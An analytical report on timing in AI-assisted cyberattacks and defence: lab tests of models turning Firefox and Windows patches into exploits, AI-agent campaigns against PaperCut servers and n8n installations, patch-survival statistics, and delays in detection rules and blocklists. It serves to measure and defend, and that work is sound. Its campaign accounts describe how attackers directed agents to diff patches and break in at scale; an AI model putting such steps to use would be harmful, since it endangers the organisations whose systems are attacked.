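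Anthropic tested its public models with their safeguards switched off. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, came fairly close to Mythos Preview at reproducing flaws but was much worse at exploiting them.

| | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws reproduced, of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox flaws reproduced in all 50 attempts | 1 | 7 |
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows flaws reproduced, of 21 | 15 | 18 |
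| Full Windows exploits | 0 | 8 |

Opus 4.5, the weakest model, reproduced two Firefox flaws and exploited none. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced one Firefox exploit. No public model produced a full Windows exploit, although Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts. The public models would therefore appear to have nearly caught up if a study measured time to the first crash, but far behind if it measured time to a working exploit.

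The samples are small. Even if the 18 Firefox flaws were a random sample, eight successes would be consistent with a true success rate of about 25 to 66 percent. But tests by outsiders show a similar pattern. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, covers 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and also gives the model the patch. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took full control of the engine in 21 cases. Only one other model did so, twice, with special software built around it. Anthropic ran the Claude attempts itself, and the benchmark's creators then checked the transcripts. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15.

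Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model in June 2026. Stronger ones have appeared since, so the best models probably need less time now than these figures indicate.

### What the test leaves out

Xiao and colleagues attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine alone because that made the results easy to check. In the full browser, an attacker who controls the engine still has to get past other barriers to reach the rest of the computer. The Windows flaws help only someone who already has an account on the machine, so a real attack would need another way in first.

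The model was also told that each change was a security fix and how serious Mozilla thought it was. Someone watching Firefox's public code in the weeks before a release would have to pick the security fixes out of the other changes. Nobody timed that step, and the comparison with the 19-day gap assumes that it takes no time. Xiao and colleagues also list finding targets, delivering the exploit and evading detection as work that a real campaign still needs.

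The experiment had no human control group, so it cannot measure the speed-up. Xiao and colleagues compare their results with history instead. The WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017, and a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks in 2023. Those intervals include however long people waited before starting work. Xiao and colleagues also cite a 2020 Mandiant study as finding that 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more. But by Mandiant's published breakdown, attackers used about 16 of the 25 within a month, so the old pace was faster than the comparison implies.

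The test leaves out some advantages a real attacker could have, so it understates the threat to defenders. The model worked alone with a shell, a text editor and a fixed budget. A skilled person could have steered it away from dead ends or paid for more attempts.

The test's most important omission for measuring adaptation is a defender who notices the attack and responds to it. Without one, the test measures how soon an attack could begin, but not the adaptation time T or the rework time R. Measuring those would require a second team, human or AI, that sees the attacks and can change the defences, and a log of when each change takes effect and when the attacker next gets through.

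### The PaperCut campaign

Real campaigns include steps that laboratory tests skip, but their timing can seldom be measured. One exception was a campaign against PaperCut, which makes software that organisations use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 the company warned of a flaw, later found to be two flaws used together, that let outsiders take over its print servers. GreyNoise, which runs decoy servers to record attacks, reconstructed what one attacker, probably a Russian speaker, did next. The attacker directed hundreds of AI agents, which ran a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding agents.

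| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates a workspace and downloads the advisory and the software, with and without the patch |
| 15:54 | Work on comparing the versions and developing exploits |
| 16:09 | A new tool lists 462 possibly vulnerable servers |
| 18:39 | First break-in at a real organisation, in Australia |
| 21:00 | Full control of that organisation's network |
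| 1 September, 08:30 | The agents launch the mass campaign |
| 23:12 | More than 223 servers broken into |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in, with at least 440 servers in all |

The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first victim in 3 hours and 55 minutes. That is within the range of Anthropic's laboratory times, although this attacker was also finding targets and building a practice network. PaperCut's flaws were probably much easier to exploit than the ones in Firefox or Windows. The security firm Huntress reports in *PaperCut Actively Exploited* (2026) that it reproduced the whole attack on a standard installation without a password.

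The same break-in looks slow when measured from the patch. PaperCut (2026) logged its first emergency patch at 16:10 UTC on 27 August, just over 98 hours before the Australian victim was breached. The workspace existed for only the last four of those hours, so even an exploit that took no time to build would have shortened the interval by just 4 percent. The attacker didn't strike sooner because they started late, and AI can shorten that delay too. The Chinese-speaking attacker in a separate campaign, described below, maintained a tool that gathered new vulnerability reports from 17 sources, used a DeepSeek model to pick out the exploitable ones, and sent alerts by chat message.

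Huntress found earlier break-ins by other attackers, at one customer on 26 August and another on 27 August. PaperCut's first bulletin already reported attacks, which makes this a zero-day, but PaperCut dates its log in Australian time, so the attacks may have begun less than a day before disclosure. CISA added both flaws to its known-exploited list on 31 August (Beazley Security, 2026). This one pair of flaws therefore gives at least four different times.

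| Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PaperCut's advisory | First known attack by anyone | About −1 day |
| PaperCut's advisory | Entry on CISA's list | 4 days |
| First emergency patch | First victim of the AI campaign | 4 days 2 hours |
| Attacker's empty workspace | First victim of the AI campaign | 3 hours 55 minutes |

A person tracking population averages would record the first or second row. A person asking what AI changed would want the last.

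Even the patch date is debatable, because PaperCut issued three emergency patches before a fully tested release on 10 September. The third emergency patch came out at 08:22 UTC on 1 September, eight minutes before the mass campaign began, and closed further routes that attackers were already using. Nearly half of the roughly 2,500 installations that Huntress tracks ran version 23 or older, which had no patch.

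GreyNoise reports that the agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Hundreds of sessions were running at once, so this figure is a poor guide to how long any one break-in took. The agents did not keep up that pace, which would have got them into about 1,500 organisations in the first hour instead of the actual 78.

Getting in was also much easier than going further. The attacker collected credentials from 280 of the 440 servers but gained domain administrator rights, which amount to control of the whole network, at only 12 of the 395 victim organisations GreyNoise identified, or 3 percent. Where the attacker succeeded, it took between five and 144 minutes. Ordinary security measures explain some of the failures, and in at least one case Cloudflare's filter stopped the attack. But the attacker also left many victims alone for days, and GreyNoise stopped watching before the attacks ended,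 so the 3 percent doesn't reflect strong defences alone.

Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* also examines this attacker's files. On 1 September the campaign software took in 517 targets, and a file from that day sorts 291 failures by cause. In 161 of them the attack ran to its last step without producing the expected result, in 60 the attacker's code ran but could not create an administrator account, and in 56 the server refused a change that the attack depended on. The rest were timeouts and unusual cases. The exploit had worked in the attacker's practice network but was evidently unreliable against hundreds of real ones, and much of the AI's work in the following days was sorting failures and rewriting the tools to deal with them.

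Blackpoint Cyber also found traces of a person giving instructions and interrupting a long scan. It concludes that the files are not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation. AI reduced the labour a person needed to run the campaign.

### Attempts come quickly, successes less so

WordPress released a patch for the flaw that defenders call wp2shell on 17 July 2026. According to ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild*, the company's decoy servers received a first probe at 08:12 UTC the next morning, and mass exploitation followed within 48 hours of the patch. We can't tell from a decoy's timestamp whether a person or a model worked out the flaw from the fix.

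Attempts and successes were much further apart with the PHP flaws of October. Moses reported on Amazon's security blog that the company's decoy recorded an attempt on 17 October from an address on a commercial anonymising network. The flaws were then still under embargo, so the people preparing the fix had agreed to keep them secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that, a day after the patches, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Experts quoted by Greig (2026) in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability of exploits* said that most of the published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

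GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports that the company's decoys first recorded related activity at 08:36 UTC on 21 October, five hours before the CVE record was published. By 28 October they had logged 209,276 attempts. The first success came that morning, six days and 15 hours after the CVE record, and a second followed from the same address. These figures don't give a success rate, because a decoy can record a success only if it runs vulnerable software set up in the way the exploit expects. Still, a defender who tracked only the number of attempts that week could not have told when attacks began to succeed.

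On 28 October, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls through PHP2Shell exploits aimed at targets in four countries, and had got into a network linked to the US government. Around the same time, SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Nobody has established how much of the exploit work AI did, so the PHP dates are a check on how long hard flaws take to exploit in the field, but they don't measure AI's speed.

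Unit 42 has described a campaign in which AI agents acted alone and failed. The Chinese-speaking attacker gave a DeepSeek model hacking tools and a starting task. In a session on 7 May 2026, the model downloaded a public exploit for a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 installations. Only one was running a vulnerable version, and its settings blocked the attack. The model compared ten other families of products and switched to n8n, a workflow tool with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100, checked roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. The exploit needed a publicly accessible form, but only one of the three had forms, and they all required a login. The model scanned 50 or more other installations and found no public forms.

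The same attacker did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers of another kind. These 14 manual successes were the only ones confirmed among more than 460 targets. The true number may be higher, because the attacker had deleted a list of further targets before Unit 42 arrived.

Unit 42 judges that the autonomous attacks narrowly failed and would have succeeded against targets with weaker settings. That is probably true, but the same could be said of most failed attacks, and a comparison with the PaperCut case better shows what made the difference. Both attackers used DeepSeek models. The agents Unit 42 describes used ready-made exploits for flaws that work only under particular settings. The PaperCut agents built an exploit from a four-day-old patch for software that was vulnerable as shipped and tested it on a practice network, with a person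 stepping in. The agents Unit 42 describes never tried to turn a patch into an exploit, so their record is no help in measuring how fast AI can do that in the laboratory, though it is quite useful for judging how far a fast exploit gets in the field.

Both records exist because of mistakes. The DeepSeek agent in Unit 42's case exposed the attacker's home directory to the internet when asked to start a file server, and the PaperCut attacker's tools were also in an open directory. Attackers who avoid such mistakes leave no such timeline, and they may be faster or slower than these two. Decoys may be a less accidental source of evidence. Between 3 October and 5 November, according to Moses, Amazon's decoys captured requests from AI agents that contained the agents' working memory from criminal campaigns.

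### When a rumour is enough

All of these clocks start with a fix or an advisory, but a case from August 2026 suggests that the start can come earlier. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. His AI agents found a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", before a public patch existed. The programmer Simon Willison commented that discovery this fast appears incompatible with the way open-source projects keep new flaws under embargo.

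This is one case, with no published times, from an expert in the software. A stranger with the same hint might have needed far longer or found nothing. Madhavapeddy also found the flaw without attacking anyone. But if the result holds more widely, attackers could use the weeks in which maintainers discuss a flaw, ask colleagues for help and prepare a patch, as well as the 19 days between a Firefox fix and its release. No public database records when those discussions begin.

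PHP2Shell is a rare case with evidence from that period. According to GreyNoise's timeline, the PHP project reserved two CVE numbers for it on the evening of 12 October, so the maintainers were already preparing to disclose by then. The attempt on Amazon's decoy came five days later. The attacker could have learned of the flaw from a leak, used agents to follow up a hint, or found it independently. To tell these possibilities apart, a project would need to log who learned of a flaw, when, and in how much detail.

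## Measuring how fast patches reach the systems that need them

AI can now build some exploits within hours of a patch's release, so the number of systems still unpatched in the first days matters more than it used to. A survival curve shows the percentage of affected systems that remain unpatched each day. It starts at 100 percent and falls as owners install the patch. The patch half-life is the time it takes to reach 50 percent.

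### Estimating the curve

Some systems will still be unpatched when a study ends, so their patch times are unknown. Suppose a company's scanner finds a flaw on ten servers, and a study counts the days from when the scanner finds the flaw on each server until the company patches that server. The company patches six servers, after 1, 2, 4, 7, 14 and 21 days. Three more are still unpatched when the study ends, 30 days after the scanner found the flaw on them. The last server is also unpatched, but the scanner found its flaw only 10 days before the study ended.

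The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, includes every server for as long as the company has watched it. On each day that servers are patched, it multiplies the estimated share still unpatched by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of servers patched that day and n is the number that were unpatched and under observation just before.

| Day | Unpatched and under observation (n) | Patched that day (d) | Share still unpatched |
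|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 14 | 5 | 1 | 48% |
| 21 | 4 | 1 | 36% |

Between days 7 and 14, n drops by two because the late server leaves the calculation on day 10. The half-life is 14 days, and 36 percent of the servers are still unpatched at the end. Counting the late server as unpatched for the whole month would have given 40 percent. The method assumes that systems which leave early are otherwise like the rest. This assumption fails if, for example, the scanner stops detecting servers because their owners have abandoned them.

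Many companies instead report the average time to close a ticket. Here that average is 8.2 days, but it covers only the six servers that the company patched. The average for all ten is at least 14.9 days, which assumes the company patches the other four the moment the study ends. The closed-ticket average can also improve when a company patches fewer servers. If the company had given up on the server it patched on day 21, the average would have fallen to 5.6 days. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* also objects that a team can improve its average by doing the easy fixes first and leaving the hard ones open.

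### Four studies of patching speed

The most quoted figures, from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, cover flaws on CISA's known-exploited list. The median time organisations took to fix such a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43, and the share they fixed completely fell from 38 percent to 26 percent. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* adds that the data cover more than 13,000 organisations in the year to October 2025, that the time is measured from detection, and that the median number of listed flaws an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16.

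The 43 days and the 26 percent are hard to reconcile if both describe the same set of flaws. The median time to patch can't be observed until half the flaws are patched, and organisations finished patching only about a quarter of them during the study. The 43 days is therefore probably the median for the flaws they did patch, which makes it a closed-ticket figure with the weakness just described.

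*Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (Moody's, 2026) uses internet scans by Bitsight, an affiliate of the credit-rating company, to follow about 9,500 organisations. The scans stopped detecting half of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities within 87 days of first detecting them. The equivalent figure was 107 days for flaws not on the list and 59 days for those that ransomware gangs are known to use. Bitsight can see about 35 percent of the listed flaws and often needs days or weeks to start detecting a new one, so the delay since disclosure is longer than 87 days. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) wrongly describes the figure as time since disclosure. The Moody's report came out in October but reuses scans from February 2026, and the same medians had already appeared in March in *AI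 is uncovering software bugs faster than firms can patch them* (Moody's, 2026). All three publications therefore rest on one set of measurements, and none can show how patching changed during 2026.

Empirical Security reports a half-life of 159 days for flaws of all kinds, based on over 3 billion findings at more than 500 firms. The data are several years old, as they come from an early volume of Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction* series. The mean time to fix in the same data is 183 days. If patching followed an exponential decline, a half-life of 159 days would imply a mean of 229 days, and a long tail would normally raise it further. The reported mean probably leaves out flaws that were still unfixed.

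The largest data set comes from Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (Qualys, 2026) draws on more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations. Each record is an instance, meaning one listed flaw on one machine. In the latest year, 68 percent of instances were still open a week after CISA listed the flaw and 35 percent after four weeks, so the half-life was roughly two and a half weeks.

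| Study | What it counts | Clock starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | A listed flaw that one organisation has fixed on every machine | Detection | Median 43 days; 26% completely fixed |
| Moody's | A listed flaw visible from the internet | First detection by an outside scanner | Half gone after 87 days |
| Empirical Security | Any flaw on any system | The day a firm observes it open | Half fixed after 159 days |
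| Qualys | A listed flaw on one machine | Entry on CISA's list | Half fixed after about 17 days |

Verizon's and Qualys's figures differ mostly because they use different units. Qualys counts instances, and owners had closed 91 percent of them by the end of its latest year. Verizon counts flaws completely fixed, which came to 26 percent. If owners patched each machine with a probability of 91 percent, independently of the others, an organisation with 14 affected machines would patch all of them only 27 percent of the time. Real machines are not independent, but a few unpatched machines per organisation are enough to turn a high rate per machine into a low rate per organisation.

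It also makes large organisations look worse on any measure that requires every flaw to be fixed. In Moody's data, 78 percent of organisations in the top tenth by internet-facing footprint had a listed flaw that had been open for at least 45 days, compared with 7 percent in the bottom tenth. The time to fix half of the flaws showed no clear relationship with size, but large organisations have far more chances to miss one.

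Restricting a study to exploited flaws would account for little more than a quarter of the gap between Moody's 87 days and Empirical Security's 159, since Moody's finds a difference of only 20 days between listed and unlisted flaws. The scanner's location probably matters more. Qualys scans from inside its customers' networks and counts huge numbers of laptops and desktops, most of which get updates automatically. Moody's covers only internet-facing systems, mainly servers and network equipment. Qualys's customers have also paid for a product that finds unpatched machines, so they may well patch faster than organisations in general.

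### Is patching getting slower?

Qualys's best-known claim is that the share of critical listed flaws still open on day 7 rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 63 percent in 2025, although organisations closed 6.5 times as many instances in 2025 as in 2022. An appendix covers the years in between, but its numbers differ slightly because its years run from November to October.

| Qualys, listed flaws | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
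|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open 7 days after CISA's listing | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| Open 7 days after detection | 62.1% | 63.5% | 58.3% | 60.2% |
| Open 28 days after listing | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Open 364 days after listing | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Median days from detection to closure, closed instances | 11 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean days from detection to closure, closed instances | 79.5 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 23.6 |

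The latest year was worse than the one before at every point on the curve, but better than the second year on day 7. By day 28, a smaller share of instances was open than in the first year, although the number open had grown about sixfold, to 184 million. Qualys cautions that the first year is unusual because CISA had just started its list. If that year is excluded, patching improved for a year and then returned to about its earlier level, a much weaker trend than the 56-to-63 comparison suggests.

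About half of the eight-point rise in instances still open on day 7 arose because owners had patched a smaller share before CISA listed the flaws. On the listing day, 80 percent of instances were open in 2023–24 and 86 percent in 2024–25. The rest of the rise came from slower patching in the first week after listing, when owners closed 25 percent of the remaining instances in 2023–24 and 21 percent in 2024–25. Measured from detection instead of listing, the rise on day 7 is only 1.9 points. So most of the change reflects when CISA listed flaws relative to when organisations detected them, and fairly little of it reflects how fast teams acted after detection.

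Qualys also argues that the end of the curve has hardened, leaving about 47 million instances that owners will not fix through normal work. Its own counts give a reason for doubt. In each of the three earlier years, owners fixed 4 to 5 million instances between day 364 and the end of observation. In the latest year the number of open instances fell only from 47.3 million to 47.1 million over that period, presumably because Qualys had watched few of those flaws for a full year. It seems to have counted any instance that was still open when it last checked as open on day 364, which is the same error as counting the late server as unpatched for the whole month. Qualys says that late listings make the end of the curve look modestly better than reality, but on these numbers they make it look worse.

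The mean in the bottom row fell by 26 percent in the latest year. Qualys takes this as evidence that organisations moved faster, but right truncation from the same short observation period would have lowered the mean even if they had not.

### Speed and load

Patching can slow down even when nobody works more slowly. A team that can install ten patches a week keeps up if eight arrive each week. If twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a week, and after half a year a new patch waits about five weeks to be installed, though each installation takes as long as before. A survival curve would look much the same if the team had instead become slower at installing patches.

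Abbasi (2026), who heads threat research at Qualys, argues in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that load explains the latest figures. Abbasi notes that the number of instances rose by 78 percent in a year, from 296 million to 527 million, and closures rose by 68 percent, while the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days. Alex Pinto, lead author of Verizon's report, takes the same view in IT Brew's *By the numbers*, saying that IT staff are not slacking and that telling them to patch faster no longer helps. According to Verizon's report, organisations close at most 30 to 40 percent of instances in the first week after detection, which Verizon and Qualys both call a possible "speed of light" for patching.

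The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The steady 9 days is a median over closed instances, so it can stay the same even if the slower half of fixes take longer. The first-week ceiling is an average over thousands of organisations, so it doesn't show what any one of them can achieve, and Empirical Security found that survival curves varied enormously between firms. Qualys also sells the automated patching it recommends for getting past the ceiling.

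Instances are also a poor measure of work. A company that pushes one browser update to 10,000 laptops closes 10,000 instances in one job, while patching ten firewalls from ten makers closes ten instances and takes ten jobs. Verizon's count of different listed flaws per organisation is closer to the number of jobs, and it rose by 45 percent, much less than the 78 percent.

The definition of load matters even more in 2026, because AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that people find. Atkinson, security chief at the non-profit Center for Internet Security, argues in *Security Stagflation* that fixing has not kept pace with finding. Atkinson reports that FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, forecast in mid-year that 2026 would bring about 66,000 new CVE records, after the numbers had run 46 percent above the February forecast. But FIRST also estimates that only about 7 percent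 of the year's new flaws are either on CISA's list or have more than a 10 percent predicted chance of exploitation, and that the number needing prompt attention has stayed close to flat. An organisation that patches by risk may therefore have noticed little change, while one that tries to patch everything has much more work. That was the situation in June, but Poireault reports that Microsoft has since broken its own record for security fixes in three consecutive monthly releases.

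Telling speed from load would take records that organisations hold and rarely publish:

- the time at which each flaw was detected, assigned, started, tested and deployed, so that waiting can be separated from working
- the number of separate patching jobs and the staff hours available for them
- the type of product, since a year with more firewall flaws and fewer browser flaws will look slow whatever anybody does
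- the same organisations in every year

If load caused the slowdown, the wait before work starts will have grown, the time from start to deployment will not, and the slowdown will be concentrated in organisations that received more jobs. If organisations with a steady load also slowed down, the cause has to be something else, such as products that are harder to patch or fewer staff. Microsoft's monthly releases vary so much in size that a company could test for the effect of load by comparing its own half-life after large and small releases. Moody's finding that patching speed is unrelated to organisation size does not show whether load slows patching, since bigger organisations usually have bigger teams.

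### Qualys's measures of exposure

Because closed tickets miss so much, Qualys proposes two other measures. The average window of exposure runs from the first use of an exploit, even if that comes before disclosure, to the average date of the fix. For a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR, attackers had an exploit 110 days before disclosure and organisations took an average of 137 days after disclosure to fix it, so the window was 247 days. The second measure, risk mass, adds up the days each machine stayed vulnerable. It equals the number of machines times the area under the survival curve, so it grows with both the number of machines and the delay.

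Qualys works through an example with Follina, a flaw in a Windows support tool that attackers used for 30 days before it became public. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines.

| Phase | Machine-days of exposure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before disclosure | 12,000 | 36% |
| Disclosure to day 23, when about half of the closures were done | 6,200 | 19% |
| After day 23 | 14,600 | 44% |

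Faster patching could not have reduced the first phase. Most dashboards track the second phase, which was the smallest. Both measures count a machine as exposed from the first attack anywhere in the world, but in those early weeks Follina's attackers were pursuing only a few chosen targets.

The same habit inflates another of Qualys's results. Qualys studied 52 flaws with well-documented attacks and found that, for 88 percent of them, organisations on average patched more slowly than attackers began exploiting the flaw. But attackers had already used 29 of the 52 by the day of disclosure, so no organisation could have patched those in time after disclosure. Of the other 23, the average organisation was too slow on about 17. Qualys acknowledges that flaws with such well-documented attacks tend to be the prominent ones. Some of the 17 still show very slow patching. For example, attackers first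 used a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server 71 days after disclosure, and the average organisation took 242 days to fix it.

### Systems that update themselves and systems that can't

In Qualys's 52 cases, the median time to close a flaw on laptops, desktops and the programs they run was consistently under 14 days, even for flaws with more than 12 million instances. Companies have automated patching for these machines, and many programs update themselves. When a program does, much of the remaining delay comes from its maker. For the Firefox flaws in Anthropic's test, a median of 19 days passed between the fix becoming public and its release, and users could not have shortened that delay.

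Network equipment and server software take longer to patch. The median was 232 days for a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE, which runs routers and switches, 231 for one in F5's network devices and 116 for one in Veeam's backup software. Updating these systems usually requires downtime, which somebody has to approve. Means are far above medians in this group. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a framework for Java applications, the median was 49 days and the mean 266. Tenable, a Qualys competitor, also supplied data to Verizon. Its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) found that more than half of the affected systems were unpatched in nearly every product category, with development tools the worst.

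Industrial control systems take even longer to patch. Moody's, citing the US standards agency NIST, says that updates need long testing, have to wait for a maintenance window, may interrupt production, and may not exist for older equipment. For these systems, the half-life reflects the owner's constraints more than the owner's diligence, so it is more useful to measure how quickly the owner can isolate them or filter the traffic that reaches them. A single half-life for a whole company hides these differences between systems, so it should come with a separate curve for each kind.

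Some evidence suggests that the flaws left open longest matter most. Across industries, Moody's found no clear relationship between the median time to fix a flaw and the rate of breaches. But industries in which more organisations had a listed flaw open for 45 days or longer had more breaches over the following two years. Those industries also tend to have more internet-facing systems, which could produce the same pattern even if patching speed had no effect.

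### Deadlines and AI-assisted patching

CISA's usual deadline for a listed flaw was 21 days in the spring of 2026, according to Moody's, with less time for flaws linked to ransomware. In Qualys's 2025 data, about a third of critical instances were still open after 21 days. CISA gave agencies three days to fix PHP2Shell in October. At the patching pace of Qualys's latest year, more than two thirds of instances would have missed that deadline. But Qualys does not report patching speed separately for the federal agencies that must meet these deadlines. Comparing agencies with similar organisations outside government, before and after a short deadline, would show whether deadlines speed up patching.

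AI might help patches reach systems faster, but the published results don't cover installation. In the final of the US government's AI Cyber Challenge in 2025, seven automated systems found 18 real flaws besides the ones the organisers had planted, and produced patches for 11, at an average cost of about $152 per completed task. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives software makers access to its models to find their own flaws. By the project's first report in May 2026, about a month after it began, under 1 percent of the flaws found had been fixed, which is another low figure recorded before slower events had time to happen. Atkinson, who cites both results, notes that engineers still have to test a patch, schedule it, install it and confirm that users have adopted it.

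The closest thing to a measurement of installation is Deniz's account of five people and Claude preparing more than 300 websites for the PHP upgrade in 24 hours. It has no comparison group, and a team of five working as hard as it could on one emergency would have been quick without AI too. A company with a large fleet could run a better test at little cost by having AI agents handle testing and scheduling for a randomly chosen half of its systems and using the usual process for the rest. It would then compare the two survival curves, along with the number of updates that broke something and had to be rolled back.

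## Measuring how fast detection rules catch up with new variants

The usual defence against a new variant is a detection rule. The time a rule takes to appear is harder to measure than patching time because variants don't get identifiers like those the CVE system gives flaws, and many variants never need a new rule.

### The rule cycle

A new rule goes through six steps, and each leaves a different kind of time-stamp.

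| Step | Usual time-stamp | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody sees the first sample | First upload to a public scanning service, or first hit on a decoy | Attackers may have used the variant for weeks by then |
| An analyst examines it | A ticket in the security company's own system | Companies rarely publish it |
| The analyst writes a rule | Creation date inside the rule, or the day it entered a public repository | Authors often add rules to an existing file, which keeps its old date |
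| The analyst tests it for false alarms | Gap between draft and release | Visible only if the draft is public too |
| The company ships it | Release date, or the first scan in which an engine flags the sample | Scans happen at irregular intervals |
| Protected systems install it | Update logs on each system | The logs stay inside the organisation |

Adaptation time ends only at the last step, but most published figures stop at the third or fifth.

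The main public source for timing antivirus engines is VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through dozens of them. *EMBER2024* (2025), a data set for testing malware classifiers, illustrates its reports with a made-up file first uploaded on 30 January 2024 and last scanned on 6 April. If an engine missed such a file the first time and caught it the second, it could have gained the rule on any of the 67 days in between. The data set's builders queried VirusTotal again after at least 90 days because engines revise their verdicts, which is sensible for labeling files but doesn't measure the delay. Measuring it would require rescanning the same new files every day. Files that an engine still missed at the end would count as unfinished, like the unpatched servers in a Kaplan–Meier estimate.

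Engines can also reverse their verdicts. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android malware with verdicts from different years, reports that engines later clear some files they first called malicious and flag some they first called harmless. An engine that flags a file on day 3 and clears it on day 20 either raised a false alarm or lost a correct detection. A study should therefore count a detection only if it lasts, say, a month.

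Old rules catch many new variants. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) used network traffic from 1,296 malware samples, 999 of which first reached VirusTotal in 2026. The traffic set off 617 rules from ET Open, a free rule set for network monitoring. Only 17 of those rules dated from 2026, while 21 dated from 2010 or 2011. When an existing rule catches a variant, the adaptation time is zero, and a study that begins with newly written rules leaves out these cases. But these counts don't give a detection rate, because they don't include the samples that got past every rule.

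### Published delays

In *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, Shoaib, Suh and colleagues (2026) searched three large collections, Sigma, Elastic and Splunk, for the first public detection rule for each of 45 flaws, most of them in web software. They found rules for 37. For 33 of those, a public exploit came before the rule, by a median of 22 days.

That median leaves out the eight flaws without a rule and the four whose exploit did not come first. Counting the four as the shortest delays and the eight as the longest would move the median from the 17th shortest of the 33 delays to the 19th, so the true figure is 22 days or a little more. The median doesn't measure how long customers went without protection, because companies also ship rules privately. Cloudflare, for example, had its PHP rules running before the flaws were public.

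*Security* (2018) compared the dates of network rules from 2007 to 2016 with the CVE dates of the flaws they covered. Many rules came two weeks or more after the CVE record, but many others came before it, often by a day and sometimes by over a month. Early network rules are useful because they can protect servers whose owners have not yet installed the patch. But some rules may only look early because the CVE record was late, which distorts the time to exploit in the same way.

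Many defenders share patterns for detecting malicious files, called rules, written in a language called YARA. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen (2026), in *Mining the YARA Ecosystem*, collected 8.4 million rules from 1,853 public repositories and found only about 94,400 distinct ones. They defined mean time to first rule as the average time from a malware family's public disclosure to its first public rule, and applied it to 14 families. The first rule took 0 days for WannaCry, 2 for the Sunburst backdoor, 79 for the BlackCat ransomware and 4,589, or more than twelve years, for QakBot. With delays this uneven, the mean mostly reflects the slowest family. The method also finds rules through file names and commit messages, so it would miss an earlier rule under another name. The first rule for a family also may not catch the variants that attackers use now.

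Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues also found a median of 4.2 years between a rule's first appearance and its arrival in a repository that copies rules from elsewhere. This probably overstates how long defenders wait, because a repository started in 2024 and filled with rules from 2018 would have a six-year lag on its first day. Some curated feeds from security companies had no lag.

Researchers have spent longer measuring phishing blocklists, which browsers use to warn people away from fraudulent sites. The best-known study is *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which has data on 4.8 million victims who visited phishing pages. Infosec Institute's *Phishing attack timeline 21 hours from target to detection* describes the first 21 hours of a campaign as the most critical. Oest and colleagues also found that a small group of campaigns accounted for 89 percent of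 victims. An average delay that gives every campaign equal weight is therefore a poor measure of how many people a blocklist protected.

Newer figures range from an hour to more than a month:

- *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports a median detection time of 42.4 days for phishing domains on the blocklist of APWG, an industry group, and a mean of 277.3 days. Another list, Phishing.Database, added domains a median of 64.4 days after APWG did.
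- *INFERMAL* (2025) found that phishing domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes if the researchers reported them to the registrar, the company that sold the domain name, and 61 minutes if they did not.

Both figures can be right. The 42 days probably run from registration, and criminals may leave a domain unused for weeks. The *INFERMAL* researchers could only report domains they already knew were malicious, so their figure excludes the time it took to recognise them. Neither figure measures the time from the first victim to the block. Reporting brought no benefit, perhaps because registrars already subscribe to lists of abusive domains, as *INFERMAL* suggests.

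*ReDence* (2026) comes closer to measuring what defenders need to know. It found 4,042 scam sites, reported all of them to four protection services, and tracked how many each service blocked over seven days.

| Service | Blocked at the time of the report | Blocked within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 16.3% | 33.0% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 15.2% | 31.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% |
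| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% |

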